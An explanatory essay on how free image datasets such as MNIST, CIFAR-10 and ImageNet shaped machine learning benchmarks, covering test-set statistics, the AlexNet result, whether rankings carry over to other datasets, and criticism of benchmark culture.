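# Open Data in Machine Learning: How Free Image Datasets Shaped Benchmarks, Reproducibility and Access for Small Labs

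## What open data means in machine learning and how image datasets came to be shared

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The examples make up a dataset. In this field, open data usually means a dataset that anyone may obtain and use for research free of charge, sometimes under licence conditions. Researchers have shared such datasets since the late 1980s, and for many of them they have also published the correct answers for the test examples. The best-known are image collections: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits; CIFAR-10, which contains very small colour photographs of animals and vehicles; and ImageNet, which contains millions of photographs grouped under thousands of nouns.

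Other fields define open data more strictly than machine learning does. *How small is big enough?* (Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez, 2025), a study of free datasets and the growth of neural networks, quotes the European Commission's definition, under which open data is available "for anyone to access, use, and share". ImageNet would not meet this definition because its users may not freely redistribute it, but machine learning researchers generally still count it as open.

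### Labels, splits and scores

A labelled example is an input together with its right answer. For a photograph, the label is often a single word, such as "cat". Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 labelled photographs of cats and dogs. The researchers shuffle them and set aside 700 as the training set. The model predicts a label for each of these, and the training procedure measures the error and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce it, repeating the process many times. The researchers use another 150 photographs, the validation set, to compare several versions of the model and choose one. The last 150 are the test set, which they ideally use only once, to score the finished model. These photographs stay out of training because a model can memorise pictures it has already seen. If the model labels 129 of the 150 correctly, its accuracy is 86% and its error rate is 14%.

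Many datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, come with only training and test sets, so users who want a validation set take it from the training set.

If the laboratory puts its photographs online with a fixed split and a rule that everyone reports accuracy on the same 150 test images, the dataset becomes a benchmark. A public ranking of the reported scores is a leaderboard. Yann LeCun, one of the makers of MNIST, kept an early leaderboard on his personal website. *Datasets*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, reproduces the list as it stood in February 1999. Error rates ranged from 12.0% for a simple linear classifier down to 0.7% for a combination of neural networks. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, includes a later version alongside the data. Its lowest error rate is 0.23%, from a 2012 committee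 of 35 neural networks.

A test score is only an estimate. If a second laboratory's model gets 132 of the 150 cats and dogs right, it scores 88% and goes to the top of the list, but three photographs separate it from the first model, and a different 150 photographs could easily have reversed the order. The chance variation that comes from testing on a finite number of examples is the sampling error. Treat each test image as an independent trial in which the model is right with probability p. Over n images the number of right answers has variance np(1 − p), so the share of right answers has variance p(1 − p)/n, and its standard error is the square root of that:

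standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

About 95% of the time, the measured accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. For a model with 90% accuracy on 10,000 test images, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. The margin is therefore about 0.6 points either way, and the true accuracy plausibly lies between 89.4% and 90.6%. For the 86% model and its 150 photographs, the margin is 5.6 points. Because the formula divides by the square root of n, halving the margin takes four times as many test images. The margin also narrows as accuracy approaches 100%. In *Cold Case*, a study of MNIST's history, Yadav and Bottou (2019) calculate a margin of 0.2 points for an error rate of 1% on 10,000 digits. They add that the formula holds only for a single use of the test set.

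Two models can be compared more precisely when they are tested on the same images. Yadav and Bottou give a case with 10,000 test digits in which the first model makes 200 errors and the second 170. Taken separately, the error rates of 2.0% and 1.7% have margins of nearly 0.3 points each, so the two ranges overlap. But the models share most of their errors. The first fails on 40 digits that the second gets right, and the second fails on 10 that the first gets right, so they differ on only 50 digits, with a net difference of 30 in the second model's favour. Chance alone would rarely produce a net difference above 1.7 × √50, or about 12. The second model is therefore better, with well over 95% confidence for this one comparison. The calculation requires both models' results on each digit, so both laboratories need the same test set.

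### Degrees of openness

Datasets differ in how much of the data outsiders can get and on what terms. MNIST and CIFAR-10 are about as open as a dataset can be. LeCun and colleagues offer MNIST without registration as four files totaling about 11.6 megabytes, one of which holds the labels of the 10,000 test digits. CIFAR-10 is a single download of about 163 megabytes from the University of Toronto. In one version, every record in both the training and test files begins with a byte that gives the image's label. In *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, Krizhevsky asks only that users cite the technical report in which he described the data.

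He names no licence, however. The University of Waikato, which hosts a converted copy, lists the licence as "Unclear". Researchers have treated both datasets as free to copy, and the copies of MNIST have proved useful. PyTorch, a common programming library for neural networks, can download MNIST for its users, and its code lists a second server as well as LeCun's. *MNIST server down*, a discussion on the PyTorch forum, shows why a second server is useful. One user warned that downloads from the original site were likely to fail and posted links to the files elsewhere.

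An organiser can also publish the training data and keep the test answers secret. The Netflix Prize, a competition run by the film-rental company from 2006 to 2009, was an early and famous case, though it concerned film ratings rather than images. Netflix published roughly 100 million ratings by nearly 500,000 subscribers and withheld about three million more for contestants to predict. It used half of these to score entries for a running leaderboard and the other half to decide who won the $1 million prize.

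ImageNet is available to researchers who accept its terms. Applicants for the full database must log in or request access, and agree to use it only for non-commercial research and education. They may share it with colleagues only if those colleagues first accept the same terms. If an applicant works for a for-profit company, the terms also bind the company. Princeton and Stanford, the two universities responsible for the database, can end anyone's access at any time. The most popular part of the collection is easier to get. It is available on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, and on Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, where users must give their contact details and accept the same terms before opening the files.

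Copyright is behind much of this. The project gathered its photographs from the web, and ImageNet states that it does not own the copyright in them. According to a University of Central Florida guide to the data, ImageNet therefore offered the general public only thumbnails and lists of web addresses, and kept the original files for students and researchers. A list of addresses lets the publisher avoid distributing other people's pictures, but it becomes less complete as owners delete photographs and websites close. Two laboratories that work through the same list a year apart can end up with different datasets, and their scores are then no longer strictly comparable. CIFAR-10's images also came from the web, yet its makers posted the image files. The terms of a dataset seem to depend at least as much on how cautious its makers were as on where the pictures came from.

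Some collections were closed, or nearly so. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009), which introduced the dataset of that name, compared it with four others, two of which were not publicly available. One, the Lotus Hill dataset, was for sale. The other came from the ESP game, an online game in which two players typed words for the same picture and tried to match each other. The paper notes that players had labelled millions of images this way but that outsiders could get only 60,000 of them.

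Companies keep much of their data private. *Datasets* reports that in speech recognition, Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft rely on proprietary recordings that outsiders know little about, and that there is no longer a major open benchmark that anyone else could use to train a competitive system. Privacy and legal risk, as well as competition, give companies reason to withhold data. After the Netflix release, the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov identified some of the supposedly anonymous subscribers by matching their ratings with reviews on a public film website. Lawsuits and a government inquiry followed, and Netflix dropped its plans for a second contest.

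### From separate collections to ImageNet

Early researchers tended to make their own test data. In the 1950s Frank Rosenblatt tested the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, on two artificial shapes, the letters E and X, which he rotated and otherwise altered. Artificial inputs let a researcher see how a system behaves under controlled conditions. But others may suspect that the researcher picked inputs to suit the method, and results are hard to compare when each group uses its own private inputs.

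David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, collected datasets from different sources for experiments. In 1987 he made them available over the internet by FTP, a file transfer method that predates the web, and his collection grew into the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Pat Langley, a researcher of the same generation, later recalled that others adopted it quickly because it was easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier findings on the same tasks. This is one participant's memory, but the repository's size, now more than 500 datasets, supports it. Most of the datasets are small tables of numbers, and the most popular gives four measurements for each of 150 iris flowers. At about the same time, a US defence research programme was paying for shared speech recognition datasets.

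Image datasets followed in the 1990s, beginning with handwriting. The US Postal Service had released 9,298 digits, some of which even people could not read. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published a far larger collection. Census Bureau employees had written its training digits and high-school students its test digits, and the employees wrote much more neatly. A model trained on the employees' digits could therefore do badly on the students' digits even if the method was good. To fix this, LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges, at AT&T Bell Labs, mixed the two sources in equal parts, made sure that no writer appeared in both the training and the test set, and scaled each digit to fit a grid of 28 by 28 pixels. The result was MNIST, short for "modified NIST".

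Most users came to MNIST through a 1998 paper, but Yadav and Bottou report that the dataset was ready by the summer of 1994, when Léon Bottou joined the work. They also found that its makers had prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000, possibly because the computers of the day handled the full set too slowly. Researchers have reported MNIST results on those 10,000 digits ever since, with a margin of error more than twice as wide as the full set would have given.

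Shared datasets of photographs of ordinary objects came later. In 2003 Fei-Fei Li, Marco Andreetto and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato collected Caltech-101, which has 101 categories of object. Most categories have only about 50 pictures, which is few for a neural network, since it needs many examples of each kind. Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and William T. Freeman built a much larger dataset, 80 Million Tiny Images, which they described in a 2008 paper and have since withdrawn. They entered tens of thousands of English nouns into image search engines and shrank every picture that came back to 32 by 32 pixels. They used the search word as each picture's label, and nobody checked the labels. Deng and colleagues estimated that between 10% and 25% of the images were correctly labelled.

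CIFAR-10 began as an attempt to clean up a small part of that collection. It is named after the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a funding body in Toronto that had supported a group around the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton since 2004, when few others took neural networks seriously. At the group's summer school in August 2008, Hinton had the students label pictures. Fergus told Souza and colleagues in an interview that he and Alex Krizhevsky, then Hinton's student, wrote the labelling program, and that Hinton chose the categories.

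Each labeller took one category, such as "ship", went through the pictures that search engines had returned for that word and for narrower words like "frigate", and rejected the wrong ones. Labellers were told that letting in a wrong picture was worse than losing a right one. They earned a fixed hourly wage, so they had no reason to hurry. Krizhevsky and his colleagues then checked every label and removed duplicates. This left 60,000 images, 6,000 in each of ten categories, which they split into 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. A companion set, CIFAR-100, has 100 categories with 600 images each. Krizhevsky, Hinton and Vinod Nair, another of Hinton's students, released both sets free on the web in 2009.

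ImageNet appeared in the same year and was much larger. Deng and colleagues, a team at Princeton led by Fei-Fei Li, took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, so that "husky" sits under "dog" and "dog" under "carnivore". Their first release had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. The images averaged about 400 by 350 pixels, well over a hundred times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. The full collection later grew to 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories.

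ImageNet had too many pictures for a small group to label, so its team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks. For each category, the team collected more than 10,000 candidate pictures from search engines, of which perhaps one in ten was right. Workers saw a set of pictures with a definition and marked those that fitted. Because workers make mistakes and disagree more on some categories than on others, the team first had at least ten people vote on a sample from each category, then used those votes to calculate how far to trust any given tally. Two votes in favour and none against made it 97% likely that a picture showed a cat, but only 83% likely that it showed a Burmese cat, so difficult categories needed more votes. Independent checkers went through 80 categories and found 99.7% of the labels correct. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part.

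When researchers say "ImageNet" today, they usually mean the subset of its images used in a yearly competition from 2010 to 2017. This subset covers 1,000 categories, 118 of them dog breeds, and has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. An accuracy of 90% measured on 50,000 images has a margin of error of less than 0.3 percentage points.

### An old ideal in a new field

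By 2009, a researcher with a new method for recognising objects could get suitable data for free, and colleagues would expect to see results on it. This expectation grew out of an older norm in science. The sociologist Robert Merton called it communalism, the principle that findings belong to everyone and scientists should disclose them. The economic historian Paul David traced the practice to the late sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when European scholars began to give up their habit of secrecy. As Souza and colleagues summarise his account, openness lasted because scientists who published first won the credit, which made their reputations.

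Krizhevsky asked users of CIFAR-10 only for a citation, which fits this account well. But the older ideal applied to discoveries and the methods behind them, while a dataset is more like a piece of equipment, which scientists in many fields have felt free to keep to themselves. The idea that researchers should also release their data developed alongside the internet, and by 2015 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had included it in its description of open science.

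Companies have also mostly used open data in their published research, even though data is often their main advantage. In *Data Engineering for Everyone*, Reddi, Diamos and colleagues (2021) examined 1,977 papers from Facebook, Google and Microsoft, nearly all from 2015 to 2020. They identified the datasets each paper used, searched the web for a public download page or code repository, and counted the paper as using open data if they found one. By this rule, 1,548 papers (78.3%) used open data, and they attributed the remaining 21.7% to internal data. The share using open data was 77% for both Facebook and Google and 80% for Microsoft.

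The method is rough because it does not separate papers that relied wholly on open data from those that also used private data, and it sampled different research areas and conferences for each company. Four of the five researchers were founding members of MLCommons, a nonprofit that builds open datasets, so they had an interest in the result. But they published their counts year by year, and the main finding does not depend on a few doubtful cases. Even if a quarter of the papers in the open group were misclassified, the rest would still make up more than half of the total. Reddi and colleagues also say that the use of open data was increasing, but their figures support this only loosely. The share for the three companies together was 75% in 2017, 78% in 2018, 76% in 2019 and 82% in 2020.

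## How a shared dataset makes comparison the centre of research

A typical machine learning paper presents a new method and a table showing its scores on a few well-known datasets, in bold, beside the lower scores of earlier methods. Open data makes these tables possible, but it is not the only reason they became the main evidence for a paper's worth. That practice began in the 1980s with a military funder that wanted to know what its grants were achieving.

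### From speech contests to ImageNet

The common task framework organises research as a contest on one problem. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide such a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem, a dataset split for training and evaluation, a measure of performance, and a public ranking. An organiser sets a problem whose answers a computer can check, such as which of 1,000 kinds of thing a photograph shows, and gives everyone the same training set. Contestants may train any kind of model on it, and one agreed formula scores the results on the test set. Researchers can then build on the leader's published method to try to beat it.

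Bill Highleyman outlined many of these principles in a 1959 doctoral thesis on handwritten characters, and mailed his data to other researchers. The framework became standard only after the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, adopted it. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces this history through interviews and archives. In the 1960s John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, wrote a pessimistic report on machine translation and then a harsher letter on speech recognition, which he said attracted funders in the same way as schemes for "extracting gold from the sea". Both fields then lost most of their funding. Elsewhere in artificial intelligence, DARPA kept giving large grants to a few laboratories with little oversight. According to a history DARPA commissioned, its programme managers often lacked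 the expertise to assess the work, and drew conclusions from a speaker's "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a competition. Teams would transcribe recordings they had never heard, the team whose system got the most words right would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987, with two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system built on rules written by experts, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from recordings which sounds tend to follow which. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's scored slightly higher. The next year five more teams took part, and the statistical model won decisively.

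The score was crude because it gave a trivial word the same weight as one the sentence's meaning depended on. It still settled a dispute that years of argument had not, and DARPA took the same approach to other practical problems, including machine translation and document retrieval.

In DARPA's contests, an organiser held the test recordings. As the framework spread, researchers could download both the training and the test examples from the UCI repository and score their own models. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, calls this the "dataset-as-benchmark paradigm" and notes that it relies on researchers' promise to fit their models using only the training data. MNIST and CIFAR-10 work this way. The ImageNet competition again had organisers, who published labelled training and validation images. From the second year on, they withheld the test labels, and contestants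 uploaded their predictions for scoring.

ImageNet's organisers had no research grants to hand out, and by then the reward was publication and reputation. Koch and Peterson report that a top benchmark score gradually replaced theoretical novelty as a necessary, though not always sufficient, condition for getting a paper into a major machine learning conference.

### AlexNet and the limits of a fair contest

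The 2012 ImageNet competition had 107 registrations and 30 submissions, according to ImageNet's slides from that year. Most of the leading teams used features designed by hand. They wrote formulas that summarised a picture's edges, textures and colours as a long list of numbers, then trained a fairly simple classifier on the lists. SuperVision, a team of Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, instead trained a convolutional neural network directly on the pixels. This kind of network passes small filters over every part of the image and learns what they should detect. Their model later became known as AlexNet.

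Each entry could make five guesses per image, and an image counted as an error only if none of the five matched its label. ImageNet's official results include these entries:

| Team | Entry | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| SuperVision (Toronto) | Neural network, with extra training images | 15.3% |
| SuperVision (Toronto) | Neural network, supplied images only | 16.4% |
| ISI (University of Tokyo) | Hand-designed features | 26.2% |
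| Oxford | Hand-designed features | 27.0% |
| Xerox and INRIA | Hand-designed features, longer lists | 27.1% |
| University of Amsterdam | Hand-designed features | 29.6% |
| Xerox and INRIA | Hand-designed features, shorter lists | 33.4% |

AlexNet beat the runner-up, ISI, by almost 11 percentage points, while the best entries of the next four teams were within 3.4 points of one another. With 100,000 test images, the margin of error on each team's score is below 0.3 points, so luck in the choice of images cannot explain the gap. ImageNet's later analysis showed that AlexNet did better than ISI on nearly all the 1,000 categories, so the win did not depend on a few kinds of picture. AlexNet's largest lead was 52 points, on weasels, and ISI's largest was 6 points, on categories such as fountains and jigsaw puzzles.

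The shared split made these comparisons possible by giving all the teams the same test photographs, labels, categories and scoring rule, so no team could gain an advantage from easier photographs or more lenient scoring. The teams decided much else themselves, and the table gives an idea of how much those decisions can matter.

The effect of extra data is the easiest to measure. SuperVision's best entry was also trained on ImageNet pictures outside the competition set, which lowered its error rate by 1.1 points. Without them it would still have won by nearly 10. The size of a system matters too. The two entries from Xerox and INRIA (a French computer science institute) used the same types of feature, but the better one described each picture with far more numbers, and its error rate was 6.4 points lower. That difference is more than half of AlexNet's lead, and it came from a change that mostly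 requires more memory and computing time. AlexNet itself had 60 million adjustable numbers and trained for about a week on two graphics processors, chips made for video games that also speed up neural networks.

Before training a model, researchers choose settings such as how much it adjusts after each error, and they tune these settings by trying different values. Krizhevsky reportedly tuned his network on ImageNet for about a year. The results page doesn't list the hours spent on tuning, so a reader cannot tell how much a rival method would have improved with the same effort.

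Teams also choose which tasks to enter. In 2012 SuperVision entered two of the three and skipped the one on distinguishing similar categories, which ISI won. In the task of drawing a box around the object, SuperVision beat Oxford on 825 of the 1,000 categories but had no consistent lead on the 239 in which objects were hardest to locate, a weakness that a single overall figure would not show.

The contest also ranked whole systems, so it could not show which part of the winner mattered. Koch and Peterson point out that AlexNet's design was nearly identical to that of a network Yann LeCun built in 1989, and they attribute its success to graphics processors and a far larger training set. The newer training techniques listed in the team's summary could also explain it. Separating these explanations requires retraining the network with one element changed at a time.

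Even so, the result changed minds. Around that time, a leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and colleagues because it used neural networks, which the reviewers thought gave no insight into how to design a vision system. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' views, Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls the stigma around deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He thinks the field might have taken many more years to accept it without benchmarks like ImageNet. His explanation can't be tested, but it is plausible. Sceptics had competed on the same test themselves, so they could hardly object that Krizhevsky had picked pictures to suit his method.

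### Whether a winner on one dataset wins on others

ImageNet's photographs are already labelled, so ranking models on them is useful only if the model that does better on ImageNet also does better on other pictures. In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros found reason to doubt this. They compared several popular image datasets and found that each had its own biases in which pictures it included and how photographers had taken them.

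Later tests gave mixed evidence on whether models keep the same order of accuracy on new data. When researchers collected a fresh ImageNet test set using the original procedure, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, yet the models stayed in nearly the same order. In 2019 Simon Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 ImageNet networks on other image collections, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the order in that study as almost perfectly preserved. But Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, note that when Kornblith's group trained networks from scratch on small, older datasets such as Caltech-101, the order was not fully preserved, although accuracy still correlated strongly with accuracy on ImageNet.

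Most of these studies took models already trained on ImageNet and tested them on new images, which often came from the same websites or showed the same categories. This is a weakness, because a stable ranking might then reflect mostly what the models had learned from ImageNet rather than their designs. To rule out this explanation, Salaudeen and Hardt built a dataset as unlike ImageNet as they could make it, matching only its scale.

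ImageNot has 1,000 categories with 1,000 images each. The categories are nouns that ImageNet does not contain, such as "cleats" and "batter". They have no particular relation to one another, whereas many of ImageNet's are dog breeds. The pictures come from LAION-5B, a public collection of more than five billion web images with captions. Salaudeen and Hardt used a language model to compare each noun's dictionary definition with the captions, and put the pictures with the closest captions in that noun's category. No person checked the labels, so many are wrong. To confirm that the two datasets differ, Salaudeen and Hardt trained a network to tell which one a picture came from, and it was right 97% of the time.

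They then trained nine network designs, from AlexNet to models of the early 2020s, on ImageNot from scratch. To avoid adjusting a network until it ranked where they expected, they fixed the tuning rules in advance. Every design got the same few settings and an equal number of trials, and they would widen the search only if some network failed to train at all.

The nine designs ranked in exactly the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Accuracy was much lower on ImageNot, ranging from about 40% for AlexNet to about 60% for the best network, EfficientNet V2, compared with 57% and 85% on ImageNet. But each design improved on AlexNet by nearly the same proportion on both datasets. The best network, for example, was right about one and a half times as often as AlexNet on each. When Salaudeen and Hardt divided every network's accuracy by AlexNet's and plotted the results for one dataset against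 those for the other, the points lay close to a straight line with a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99.

The ImageNot result is strong evidence that the progress of the 2010s was more than skill at one collection of photographs. It is weaker evidence that a field built around ImageNot would have made the same discoveries. All nine designs became famous, mostly through their success on ImageNet. The experiment shows that such designs also do well on ImageNot, but it does not test those that researchers dropped because they did poorly on ImageNet, some of which might have done well on ImageNot. The nine also span about a decade of improvement, so most are easy to rank. When the same designs were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the error bars of most of the best ones overlapped.

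In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where he is a director, Moritz Hardt argues that rankings are "the primary scientific export" of benchmarks because they carry over from one dataset to another and accuracy figures do not. By this reading, a benchmark can show that network B beats network A, but a score of 85% describes B's accuracy only on that set of pictures. A company learns little from that score about how often the model will fail on the company's own images. Hardt helped run the ImageNot experiment and so has a stake in the conclusion, but Freiesleben and Zezulka, who do not share that stake, also hold that ImageNet results support inferences only about rankings.

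The lesson has limits. Hardt says that the stability of the ImageNet years does not extend to language models, which train on different and often unknown data and compete on bundles of many tasks. Among image models, that stability also weakens as the task moves away from sorting ordinary photographs. *LOVM* (2023), a study of how to choose between models that link pictures and text, used ImageNet accuracy as a simple baseline for predicting which model would do best on other datasets. Because this baseline ranked the models in the same order for every dataset, it missed real changes in the order from one dataset to the next.

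### The benchmark lottery and construct validity

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argue that a method can win because researchers happened to settle on tasks that suit it. Their clearest figures come from SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. They ranked more than 55 models on every possible selection of four of these tasks. Across the 70 selections, six different models came first, and there were nearly 60 different top-three rankings. They report a similar situation for a benchmark of 19 visual tasks that includes satellite images and medical scans as well as ordinary photographs.

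This seems to contradict ImageNot, but the two studies compared different things. Many of the SuperGLUE models were variants of a single design with one component changed, so their scores were presumably close enough for a small shift to reorder them. SuperGLUE's tasks also differ from one another more than two collections of labelled photographs do. Together, the results suggest that large differences between methods survive a change of dataset, while small ones often do not. AlexNet's lead in 2012 was large, but most papers beat the previous best by a small margin, such as half a point, which is much weaker evidence of a better method.

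Even a benchmark that ranks models consistently may measure the wrong thing. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is how well a test measures what it claims to measure. An intelligence test can give the same person the same score every week and still measure something other than intelligence. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the idea to ImageNet by separating three claims that a researcher might base on a model's score: that the model would do equally well on more pictures of the same kind, that it would do as well on other image datasets, and that it is good at image classification in general. Evidence for one claim is not enough to establish the next.

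They find the first claim well supported, with some concern about repeated use of the same test images. The second mostly holds for rankings but fails for accuracy. The third is weakened by how ImageNet defines success. Every image has one label, but they cite an estimate that about 20% of the images could reasonably have several. The competition's five guesses per image were meant to allow for this. But if a picture is labelled "miniature schnauzer", a model that answers "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" gets full marks, while a model that names two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets none, even if the photograph shows a schnauzer-like dog on a street with a mailbox and a sign. When experts supplied several labels for each image, the differences between models shrank, so some of the progress in the table came from models getting better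 at guessing which of several correct answers the labeller had picked.

### How research gathers on a few datasets

If the choice of benchmark can affect which methods look good, it matters how many benchmarks a field uses and who makes them. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied this with records from Papers With Code, a website where volunteers and software had linked machine learning papers to the datasets they used. They downloaded the records in June 2021 and grouped the papers by task, such as face recognition or image generation. After cleaning, their main sample covered 133 tasks, 2,063 datasets and 26,691 papers. Many papers used several datasets, so the sample contained 49,008 dataset uses.

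For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. It is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. If there are n datasets, x_i is the number of uses of dataset i, and x̄ is the average number of uses, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Koch and colleagues multiplied the result by n/(n − 1) to correct a bias in small samples. Suppose a task has four datasets, one used 70 times and the others 10 times each, for an average of 25. The difference of 60 between the popular dataset and each of the others appears six times in the double sum, totalling 360. Dividing by 2 × 16 × 25 = 800 gives 0.45, and the correction raises this to 0.60. The median across tasks in 2020 was also 0.60, so dataset use in the typical task was about as unequal as in this example. After allowing for the size and age of the tasks,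 they estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. Computer vision followed the general trend, while the rise was smaller in language research.

The trend needs careful interpretation because a Gini coefficient rises both when popular datasets attract more papers and when researchers release many new datasets that hardly anyone uses. Volunteers maintained much of the record, and it covered recent papers better than old ones. Koch and colleagues repeated the analysis with other choices and found the overall rise largely unchanged. The level of concentration in 2020 does not depend on the trend.

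Researchers also borrow datasets from other tasks. In more than half of computer vision communities, at least 71.9% of dataset use involved data made for a different task. In image generation, an extreme case, only 7.49% of papers tested on a dataset built for that task, and many of the rest used datasets made for object recognition.

To find out who made the popular datasets, Koch and colleagues assigned each one to the institution of the last-named author on the paper that introduced it. Twelve institutions accounted for more than half of 43,140 uses. They describe the twelve as elite and primarily Western, and their map of all the institutions includes both companies and non-profit organisations. MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet came from similar institutions, namely Bell Labs, Toronto and Princeton. In face recognition, companies, the US military or the Chinese government were the sole funders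 of four of the eight leading datasets. One of these, Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, was withdrawn after a dispute over privacy.

Twelve institutions decided which categories the labels would cover and which pictures would count as typical, and thousands of later papers inherited those decisions, though the institutions do not control what everyone else studies. Koch and colleagues see a self-reinforcing process, in which a dataset's fame attracts more users and adds to the standing of the institution behind it. They also give ordinary reasons for concentration. Large datasets are expensive, some need data that few institutions can get, and a community has to work on the same benchmark for a while to find out whether it is any good.

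### Benchmark culture and its defenders

Borrowing is easiest to justify if a dataset measures something general. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues object to this assumption in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, a 2021 paper that shares two authors with the study by Koch and colleagues. They argue that researchers treat a few influential benchmarks, including ImageNet, as milestones towards general abilities such as visual understanding. In their view, no dataset can be such a milestone, however large, because any dataset is a limited sample that particular people collected for a particular purpose.

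Recent language benchmarks also support the objection. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examined the benchmarks that AI developers highlight when they release models. The makers of many of these benchmarks play down construct validity and present results as signs of progress towards artificial general intelligence. They say the benchmarks measure knowledge or reasoning broadly, but the tests mostly cover science and engineering subjects, especially mathematics.

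If nine networks rank in the same order on ImageNet and ImageNot, which have no categories in common, then ImageNet measured something broader than the ability to sort its own photographs. It still measured only skill at assigning one noun to one picture, and Raji and colleagues are right that this falls far short of understanding a scene. Their criticism is compatible with the claim that ImageNet tracked real improvements in network design.

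Koch and Peterson argue more broadly that benchmarking has narrowed the whole field. They estimated how many papers appeared on different machine learning techniques between 1993 and 2018. Work on neural networks took off in 2013, the year after AlexNet, while work on the alternatives stayed roughly flat, so its share of the growing field shrank. They argue that when a paper needs a record score, the safest career move is to improve the current leading method slightly. For a decade the most reliable improvement was to make a neural network larger and train it on more data. Methods that were easier to explain, or that learned from fewer examples, got no credit for these strengths in a table that listed only accuracy. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, after farms that grow a single, very productive crop. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation,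 takes up the argument and adds Koch's list of the monoculture's ill effects, which includes privacy violations, harm to badly paid data workers and heavy energy use.

Benchmarking alone cannot have produced a monoculture in machine learning. In Koch and Peterson's history, benchmarks had dominated for some 25 years before 2012, but the field remained varied, with decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks each having periods of popularity. Koch and Peterson accept this and argue that graphics processors and large datasets then favoured one family of methods, which technology companies had the money to exploit. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later paper of theirs, describes a "symbiosis" in which benchmarks rewarded the accuracy of large networks, while the networks were so hard to interpret that reviewers had little except benchmarks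 to judge them by.

Defenders of benchmark culture point to its record of settling disputes. In 1987 and 1988 a statistical method beat the rules that experts preferred on a shared test, and in 2012 a kind of network that much of the field had dismissed did best on another. Both results went against prevailing opinion, which is evidence against the view that benchmarks only encourage small steps along a known path. Before DARPA's contests, a small group of well-connected scientists received most of the money, and rival schools argued for decades without resolving much. Koch and Peterson themselves conclude that the field made its most dramatic progress after it accepted outside tests, and largely because of them.

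In his essay, Hardt lists the usual complaints about benchmarks, including narrow goals, gaming, bias and the advantage they give big companies, and writes, "All of this is true." He still argues that anyone who accepts that progress in artificial intelligence is real must accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked. This is a persuasive answer to someone who thinks the scores are meaningless, but it does not answer Dehghani and colleagues, who ask how far other kinds of model would have come with the same money, talent and computing power. Neither side can settle that question from the historical record, because there is no field without benchmarks to compare with.

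Some critics want to replace the standard, not just improve the tests. *Position* (2026) argues that machine learning research should be valued for its ideas, supported by experiments designed to test them, and that a small gain on a leaderboard should count for little. A paper on a new kind of filter, for example, would have to show that the filter detects what its inventors say it does. But reviewers would again have to judge which ideas are interesting, the kind of judgement that contests replaced.

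### What openness causes and what incentives cause

Free datasets and competition for high scores can occur separately, though critics of benchmark culture sometimes write as if they were one thing. DARPA's contestants competed for a grant on recordings that nobody outside the agency's programme could study in advance. ImageNet's contestants were tested on images whose labels the organisers withheld, and Netflix's on hidden film ratings. In these cases, the competitive pressure came from a ranking with a prize attached and did not depend on publishing the test answers.

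Researchers have also shared data without fixating on one number. In the early years of the UCI repository, machine learning papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples. A method that did well with little data looked good on this graph even if another eventually overtook it. Pat Langley, as editor of the field's first journal, asked for theoretical and psychological evaluation as well as experiments. Koch and Peterson report that tables showing only accuracy have largely replaced the curves. Plotting the curves requires only the same free data, so the change must have come from what authors and reviewers wanted to see.

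In more than half of the tasks that Koch and colleagues studied, at least 62.5% of the different datasets in use had been made for that task, yet researchers used them less than datasets borrowed from other tasks. Most of the less-used datasets were presumably also free to download, so openness cannot explain why some datasets became standard and others did not.

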